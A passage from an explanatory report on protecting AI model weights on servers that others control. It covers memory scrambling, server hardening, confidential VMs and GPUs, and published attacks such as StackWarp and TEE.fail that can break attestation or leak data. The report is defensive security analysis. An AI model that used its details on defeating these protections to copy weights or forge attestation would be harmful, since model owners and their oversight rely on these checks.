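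| With CloakLM | Over 8 minutes | 2.8 hours | 21 minutes |

A better copying tool could shorten these times. The link in the test could carry 32 GB per second, fast enough to move 48 GB in 1.5 seconds, so its capacity probably wasn't the reason the copy took 45 seconds. A delay also helps only if somebody notices the copying and stops it, and the weights may stay in memory for weeks.

The scrambling may be easier to undo than the tests suggest. A more capable attacker could look for statistical patterns in the pages, or match them against a public model from which the stolen one was fine-tuned. An attacker may not need to guess the order of the pages, because GPU memory can also hold the page tables that show where each page belongs. Zhang and colleagues found these tables in their memory copies. Jain and colleagues exclude attackers who can read the page mappings, but when GPU memory holds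 the tables, anyone who copies all of it gets the mappings too. The attacker would then only have to work out the order of the layers, which is much easier.

CloakLM does not defend against a compromised operating system, hypervisor or GPU driver on the server. An attacker with root access could turn off the extra traffic or use PyTorch to read the weights by name. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this and say they aim to make theft harder, not to keep the weights secret.

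One of the attacks the paper tests requires privileged access to the victim's server, which the paper rules out. It cites Zhang and colleagues as showing that a separate host can copy all of a GPU's memory at high speed without access to that server. But their copying tool was a modified driver on the GPU's own host, and anyone who can install one already controls the host's kernel. The 45-second figure is therefore plausible for privileged software on the same server, but it isn't evidence that a neighbouring machine can do the same.

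CloakLM is a more plausible defense against someone who attaches a recording device to the PCIe link, as in the Hermes attack. In a simulation of that attack, changing the loading order alone reduced the copied classifier's accuracy from about 90% to 50%, no better than guessing between its two categories.

### Ordinary hardening

Operators can also close many routes to privileged access with standard settings. The IOMMU should be on for every device, and the firmware should enable it before the operating system starts, since a malicious card could otherwise alter memory during startup. These settings block the direct route that Eclypsium demonstrated from a compromised DPU to the host's memory, and they stop Rowhammer attacks that rely on unrestricted DMA from the GPU.

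The operator can turn on error correction for the GPU's own memory. The Hacker News (2026) lists error correction among the memory makers' defences against Rowhammer, and it is still worth using even though *GPUThor* got past it on one card.

Secure Boot should also be on, and Linux can extend its signature check to kernel modules, so that even root can't load an unsigned one. This would block the LiME forensic module and a modified GPU driver like the one Zhang and colleagues built, unless the attacker could get them signed. The signature check doesn't help if an attacker exploits a flaw in a signed driver that is already running.

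Linux has a setting that stops all processes, including root's, from attaching a debugger to another program. Once it is on, nobody can turn it off until the next restart. The operator should also disable GPU debugging tools and crash dumps, which save memory to disk when a system fails. An intruder with root can still replace the serving program with a version that copies the weights as it loads them, so the operator has to restrict and monitor changes to that program too.

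The BMC and DPU need their own protection. Operators should keep their management ports on an isolated network, install firmware updates promptly and prevent the main operating system from rewriting their firmware. That last step matters most on bare-metal servers that several customers rent in turn.

| Measure | Attackers it can stop | Attackers who remain |
|---|---|---|
| IOMMU on | Someone who controls a DPU, network card or GPU and tries to read the host's memory | Anyone who controls the kernel or hypervisor |
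| GPU error correction on | Most Rowhammer attackers | A patient attacker with several flips in the right place, or anyone with privileged access |
| Secure Boot and signed modules | An intruder who starts an altered system or loads a new kernel module | Someone with a flaw in signed software, or a BMC that can switch Secure Boot off |
| Debugging interfaces disabled | An intruder or employee with root who uses standard tools | Someone who can run kernel code or replace the serving program |
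| BMC and DPU locked down | Outsiders on the network and earlier customers of the server | Staff who manage those devices |
| A separate virtual machine for each customer | A customer who escapes from a container | Someone with a hypervisor flaw, or the operator |

All these settings protect the operator's server from other people. The operator can reverse every one of them, so a bank's hardened server does not protect a licensed model from the bank.

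A physical TPM can partly fill this gap on an ordinary server. It records hashes of the firmware and operating system during startup, much as NitroTPM does for an instance, and signs them with its own key. A model owner could supply a locked-down system with no administrator login and release the weights' key only to a server whose signed hashes match that system. The bank's staff would then need to find a flaw in the running software or tamper with the hardware to get the weights. The weights would still be readable in main memory, and the hashes would not reveal an intruder who took over the kernel after startup.

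## What does a trusted execution environment close off, and what does it leave open?

A TEE stops the operator's privileged software from reading a model in memory, and it lets the model's owner check this remotely before releasing the weights. For large models, the usual setup combines a confidential VM on an Intel or AMD processor with an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode. This blocks most of the ways a host can copy or alter a model. The owner still has to trust the chip makers and all the software inside the VM. Researchers with physical access to servers have also broken some of the processor features this setup relies on.

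### One protected launch, step by step

Suppose an AI company installs its model on a bank's servers. The company builds a guest image containing the operating system, GPU driver and serving program, and calculates the measurement (a hash) that the processor should report for it. It encrypts the weights and gives the key to a key service, with a policy listing the measurements for which the service may release the key. Under the division of roles in NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the bank decides who may send prompts and what the serving program may log, but it never receives the key or the unencrypted weights.

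The weights then arrive on the bank's disks encrypted, so they are useless to an employee who copies the file, as happened with "miqu", or to an intruder who clones the virtual disk.

Next, the bank's hypervisor starts the confidential VM. The processor measures the image as it loads and creates a new encryption key for this VM, which the host cannot obtain. The processor encrypts data before it leaves the chip for the VM's private memory. If the host tries to read that memory through the kernel's direct mapping, a snapshot or introspection, it gets encrypted data or no data. The processor also blocks or detects changes, so the host can't rewrite the model's standing instructions or a user's prompt. Network cards and DPUs can't reach the private memory by DMA, which closes the route that Eclypsium demonstrated.

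The GPU also has to start in confidential mode. When it does, a chain of small security processors on the card boots, running only NVIDIA-signed firmware, and a firewall blocks the host's routes into the card.

In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues tested this firewall on an H100 by reading all 16 MB of the card's control register range, four bytes at a time. In confidential mode, 99.78% of about 4.2 million reads returned zero and 1,042 returned nonzero values. The researchers want NVIDIA to explain what those 1,042 positions do. The firewall also closes the window through which a host can normally read GPU memory. In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) report that confidential mode also disables the card's hardware debugging port and gives the BMC only basic information about the card's health.

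With a trusted execution environment, the GPU driver runs inside the confidential VM, where the host can't take it over. The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which keeps the secret hidden from anyone watching the connection. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from this secret for different channels and directions.

The processor and the GPU each produce attestation evidence, because the exchange doesn't prove that the card is genuine or properly configured. The processor signs the VM's measurement. The GPU signs a report of 64 records covering its firmware and settings, using a key that traces back to one NVIDIA fused into the chip during manufacture. A verifier checks that NVIDIA hasn't revoked any of the certificates and compares the records with NVIDIA's published reference values. It uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, because a compromised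 driver could supply a false one. These checks detect an ordinary GPU, a card with altered firmware and a card with confidential mode switched off.

The key service then compares all the evidence with the company's policy. A well-designed service also checks that the evidence includes a random challenge it sent earlier, so the bank can't reuse an old report from a machine it has since altered. If everything matches, the service encrypts the key to the weights so that only this VM can decrypt it. If a bank employee had replaced the serving program with one that copies the weights, the measurement would have changed and the service would not release the key.

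The key service makes the attestation check compulsory. According to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), the driver accepts no work in full confidential mode until either the attestation software or the user sets a "ready" flag. A careless customer could therefore set the flag by hand and skip the check, but would not receive the key needed to run the weights.

Finally, the VM decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU. The GPU can't read the VM's private memory, so the driver encrypts each block again and puts it in a shared staging buffer:

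(encrypted block, tag) = AES-GCM(key, counter, block)

The GPU fetches the block, checks the tag and decrypts the contents into its protected memory. Someone recording the PCIe link, as in the Hermes attack, sees only encrypted data, and so does a root process reading the staging buffer. If the host alters a block, the tag no longer matches. If it resends an old block, the check fails because the GPU's counter has advanced. On Blackwell cards with a compatible processor, the hardware can encrypt the PCIe link itself, which removes the need for a staging buffer.

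Prompts and answers take the same route between the VM and the GPU. They are fully protected only if the user's encrypted connection also ends inside the VM. When the VM shuts down, the hardware destroys the keys and clears the GPU's memory before another customer can use the card.

### Is GPU memory itself encrypted?

Whether data in GPU memory is encrypted in confidential mode depends on the card, and published descriptions disagree. Jain and colleagues, who developed CloakLM, describe the memory's contents as plaintext behind access controls. Asad and Grunseid write that the data stays encrypted in GPU memory too.

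Jain and colleagues are right about the H100. Gu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it relies only on access controls, such as the firewall, and does not encrypt its memory during use. The GPU sets aside perhaps 90% of its memory as a protected region and processes plaintext there at full speed.

The evidence suggests that the B200 and B300 also leave GPU memory unencrypted, but it is weaker. Asad and Grunseid list PCIe transfers, the command channel and NVLink as encrypted on the B200, but not GPU memory, and they did not audit any security property. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) state in *Confidential LLM Inference* that the Blackwell B100 does encrypt its GPU memory (HBM), but they could not rent one in confidential mode to test this.

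NVIDIA's documents don't clearly support that statement. Nertney and Mandakolathur refer once to keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", but when they describe the data's path, the GPU decrypts everything on arrival. In the August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA says that traffic to the memory chips is encrypted on one Blackwell card, the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, but doesn't say this about the B200.

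The difference probably comes from where the memory is. HBM sits in the same package as the GPU, so an attacker would have to open the package and probe tiny connections without destroying the chip. The RTX PRO 6000 uses separate memory chips on the circuit board, where the wires are easier to reach.

Public information about the Rubin generation doesn't establish whether data is encrypted in memory. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every bus across its 72 GPUs and 36 processors, but a bus carries data between components, so encrypting it doesn't mean that data stored in memory is also encrypted. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises protection for memory but doesn't specify whether this means encryption or access control.

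| GPU | Data in GPU memory in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| H100 and H200 (Hopper) | Plaintext behind a firewall |
| B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | Probably plaintext behind a firewall |
| RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition (Blackwell) | Encrypted |
| Rubin | Not publicly documented |

The firewall does more than encryption to protect against privileged software. A GPU that encrypted its memory would still have to decrypt it for any request it accepted, so an attacker who got past the firewall could probably read the weights either way. Encryption mainly helps against someone who attaches equipment to the memory.

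### What the host can still see and disturb

Gu and colleagues examined six kinds of traffic between the confidential VM and an H100, and found small leaks in most of them. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but leaves information about the command queue in plaintext, so the host can see when the driver sends commands. The host might also make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder some commands by editing the queue's position markers.

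A host could also estimate the size of transfers between the driver and the GPU's control processor from how long they take. The researchers recorded 4,394 of these transfers and found that large ones took noticeably longer than small ones. The signals that report when the GPU has finished erasing memory also lack protection, so a host might be able to tamper with them.

None of these findings let Gu and colleagues read weights or prompts. But most weights and prompts travel through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs. The relevant parts of CUDA are closed source, so they could only infer how that traffic is protected, and they listed its security as unknown. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

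NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes describe another weakness. On servers that join eight Hopper GPUs in one confidential VM, the software could not replace its encryption keys while the VM was running, so an attacker with root on the host could collect large amounts of encrypted traffic and try to break the key. NVIDIA told users to restart the VM if they wanted new keys. Breaking AES this way would still be extremely difficult, so mistakes in a service's own software are a greater risk.

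### What NVIDIA's threat model leaves out

NVIDIA lists seven dangers that confidential computing does not protect against: a malicious guest image, vulnerable inference code, an application that logs users' data, a compromised attestation or key-release administrator, side channels, physical attack and denial of service.

A malicious guest image mainly threatens the data owner. The processor will correctly measure and attest even a program that sends every prompt to the model's developer. The bank in the example therefore has to know what code the approved measurement represents. It could ask for the source code, hire an auditor or require a reproducible build, which lets anyone compile the source and confirm that it produces the same image.

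A flaw in non-malicious software can also expose the model. Wiz's attack on the Triton server gave an outsider control of the serving program. In a confidential VM, that program still has access to decrypted weights and prompts, so the attacker would too. Attestation wouldn't reveal the intrusion, because it normally takes place at startup and the approved image already contained the flaw. The operator can also read prompts if the application writes them to an ordinary log outside the VM.

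The person who controls the key service can defeat the protection by approving the wrong measurement. NVIDIA's design therefore gives control of the keys to people who don't normally administer the servers. In a small company, though, the same few employees may control the keys and run the servers.

The operator can also switch off the server, block its network or refuse to start the VM. This doesn't reveal the weights, but a model owner who depends on a customer's hardware can't guarantee that the service stays available.

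### Software attacks on confidential VMs

A hostile host can also look for flaws in the processor's protection. Gu and colleagues cite eight works on security flaws in AMD's SEV-SNP and four on flaws in Intel's TDX, published between 2022 and 2026. One of the newest, TELESCOPE, leaks data from a TDX machine through performance counters on a neighbouring processor core.

In January 2026, researchers at Germany's CISPA centre disclosed StackWarp, an attack on AMD processors. It lets a malicious host shift a confidential VM's stack pointer, which tells a program where to find its working data and where to continue after finishing a function. The host does this from the second hardware thread on the same processor core, without reading the VM's memory. The researchers used the attack to recover a private key, log in without the right password and run code in the VM's kernel, which would let an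 intruder read the model's weights. AMD has released a fix.

In a joint review of TDX 1.5 published in February 2026, Google and Intel found five vulnerabilities. One let a malicious host make a VM debuggable during live migration to another server, and then read its decrypted contents. Intel has fixed the flaws.

Security fixes protect the model only if its owner requires them. The attestation evidence includes the version of the processor's security software, so the owner should update the key service's policy to reject vulnerable versions. Otherwise, a hostile operator could leave a server unpatched and still receive the key.

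### Attacks that need physical access

Three attacks published in autumn 2025 used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket. The attacker has to open the server to install it and also run privileged software on the machine. An outside hacker would rarely be able to do both, but a dishonest operator could.

| Attack | Memory | Equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
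| Battering RAM | DDR4 | An interposer costing about $50 | Access to data protected by Intel SGX, and a break in AMD SEV-SNP's attestation |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Theft of an Intel SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Theft of secrets from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP machines, including Intel attestation keys |

SGX is Intel's older TEE, which protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. Battering RAM secretly redirects memory addresses after the server's startup checks. WireTap and TEE.fail record encrypted data on its way to memory. The processors they target encrypt the same data at the same address identically each time, so an observer can recognise repeated values and use them to work out a secret key.

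TEE.fail matters most for AI because it works on DDR5 memory, which current servers use. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can sign a false statement that a model is running in a confidential VM. TEE.fail also shows that this could undermine NVIDIA's GPU protection, because a genuine GPU can produce valid evidence while the processor's evidence is false. A key service that accepted both would give an unprotected machine the key to the model's weights.

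Intel and AMD responded that such physical attacks fall outside their threat models. NVIDIA aims to protect against basic devices attached to PCIe and memory connections, but Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude "sophisticated physical attacks". A company that rents confidential machines from a large cloud can partly rely on the cloud's guards and cameras, but one that sends its model to a customer's building has no such safeguard against the customer.

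### The host's security tools stop working too

A confidential VM also blocks defensive introspection, so the operator's hypervisor can no longer look inside the guest for hidden malware.

*RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker could exploit this by breaking into the VM through its network software and installing a rootkit, malware that hides itself by altering the kernel. The rootkit can then steal weights or change answers, and the cloud company's malware scanner can't inspect the VM because the hardware keeps the company out.

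An earlier system, 00SEVen, addressed the problem for AMD's SEV-SNP, which allows several privilege levels within one VM. 00SEVen runs its scanner at the highest level, where the guest's kernel can't alter it. Arm's confidential VMs don't have these levels, so RealmEye puts the scanner in the Realm Management Monitor, a small trusted program that manages the VMs and already has access to their memory.

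The scanner can pause the VM, read its memory and registers, and send encrypted results to the VM's owner through the hypervisor, which can't read them. Qu and colleagues also considered a hostile hypervisor that warns the rootkit before each scan so that the rootkit can temporarily restore the kernel. To counter this, RealmEye can choose its own scanning times and hide them from the hypervisor.

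RealmEye detected Diamorphine, a real rootkit, both when it hid processes and when it altered the table that directs programs' requests to the kernel. The tests ran on Arm's simulator, so they don't show how fast or reliable the scanner would be on a real server. RealmEye also adds code to the most trusted part of the system, where a flaw could affect every confidential VM on the machine.

Investigators face the same problem after an attack, because the host can no longer take a useful memory image for a tool like AiP. An owner who might want to investigate a confidential VM needs to build a way to collect evidence into the guest image before launch. That feature needs its own access controls, or an intruder could easily use it to copy the weights.

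### How much performance it costs

Recent tests of well-configured systems show a loss of a few percent for inference. The figures vary with the model, hardware and software:

| Test | Setup | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, one H100 rented from Azure, vLLM | 4.4% to 7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7 with 229 billion weights, four B200s, adjusted SGLang | About 1.5% |
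| Asad and Grunseid | The same model on eight B200s | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight B200s | 10% to 13% |
| NVIDIA | Qwen3.5 with 397 billion weights, HGX B300, adjusted SGLang | 1.0% to 7.5% |

NVIDIA's table shows an average performance loss of about 4% across 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. Only two combinations reached 98% of normal performance, though NVIDIA summarises the result as "up to 98%". Losses were generally smaller with longer prompts, ranging from 1.0% to 3.6% with 8,192 input tokens, compared with 2.0% to 7.5% with 1,024.

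Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in showing that the performance loss is small. But their method is careful. They compared runs on the same machine, disks and GPUs, changing only the protection. They also report bad results, including a performance loss of about 35% to 39% on a single B200 with an unmodified version of SGLang, a program for serving language models. Better settings and software fixes reduced the single-GPU loss to under 1%.

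Most of that loss arose because confidential mode makes SGLang wait for each new token to arrive from the GPU instead of preparing the next step in the meantime. The GPU's calculations barely slowed down, but the processor takes longer to start each small program on the GPU because it sends the command over an encrypted channel. In a test on one B200, starting a program took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without. Generating one token in the researchers' test program needed about 181 such commands, and the time per token rose from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When they bundled all the commands into one, it rose only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds.

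Loading the model also takes longer because the processor must encrypt the weights. The protected PCIe path carried about 10 GB per second, so the 140 GB example model would take about 14 seconds to reach a single B200. That delay would hardly matter for a service that starts once and runs for weeks, but it would matter for one that frequently swaps models. The tests did not measure how long attestation or starting the confidential VM takes.

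A trusted execution environment can add more overhead when a model spans several GPUs. The overhead is high during training because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data over NVLink. On older H100 systems, Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB per second when several single-GPU confidential VMs work together, compared with 40 GB per second without protection.

A small model can run without a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran the same Llama 2 model on a single Intel processor and found that TDX reduced throughput by roughly 5% to 10%. The processor was much slower than an H100 but cheaper to rent. For short prompts and few simultaneous requests, the confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as the processor. The two cost about the same once 128 requests ran together. For a model that needed two processors, the TDX overhead was higher, at 12% to 24%.

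### Who asks for TEEs, and who uses them

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels for AI companies. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are meant to withstand leading state-backed hackers and the most capable nation-states. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at both levels when it is available. The weights' encryption key should be created inside the TEE and stay there, and the TEE should run only signed and audited code.

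RAND also asks for protection against physical attacks, which current products don't fully provide. The TEE.fail attack used equipment costing under $1,000, which a state could easily afford. A company aiming for SL4 or SL5 would therefore need to strictly control the building as well as the chips.

In their 2025 design, Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting users' data and protecting the model as separate goals, since a service may need only one. They also describe accelerators that could receive the weights' key directly. The host would then pass encrypted data to the accelerator without being able to read it, and wouldn't need its own TEE. NVIDIA's current arrangement needs two TEEs because the program in the confidential VM decrypts the data before encrypting it again for the GPU. For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner may want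 to isolate the weights from the start of training, so that even its own staff can't read them directly.

The best-known deployed services protect users' text. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. It runs on Apple's own chips and has no remote login or general debugging tools. Apple publishes the servers' software, and a user's device sends data only to a server that can prove it runs a published version. Meta introduced Private Processing in 2025, which uses confidential VMs and NVIDIA's confidential mode for AI features in WhatsApp. Google's Private AI Compute, launched in November 2025, runs AI features for Pixel phones on Google's own AI chips.

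These companies control both the model and the service, so they don't need a TEE to hide the weights from a separate operator. The TEE instead protects users from the companies' staff and from intruders. Apple and Google each still design the main chips and run the servers, much as AWS does with Nitro. Published software and outside audits give users more to check, but users still have to trust the company's hardware.

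Businesses can also rent the technology. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave, IBM Cloud, Lambda and Nebius among the cloud companies adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing. The list doesn't show how many of their customers turn it on.

In September 2026, OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for companies that want to place a model on someone else's hardware. It gives model owners a common way to specify where their weights may be decrypted. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, a key service checks a new challenge and evidence from the processor and, where required, the GPU before it releases the key. The owner can later withdraw permission, which would stop the next launch but couldn't recover weights already copied.

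OPAQUE says it ran the full exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers at Azure and Google Cloud. The public demonstration, by contrast, runs the key service and the protected program together in one ordinary Python process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The accompanying 91 tests check that the code follows the standard's logic but skip the cryptographic check of GPU evidence, so an owner still has to test the hardware that will hold the weights.

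The standard also can't detect a forged statement signed with a stolen attestation key. Help Net Security notes that the signature would be valid, and that OPAQUE acknowledges the research on physical attacks. An owner can refuse evidence from the chip the key came from, but only after someone discovers the theft.
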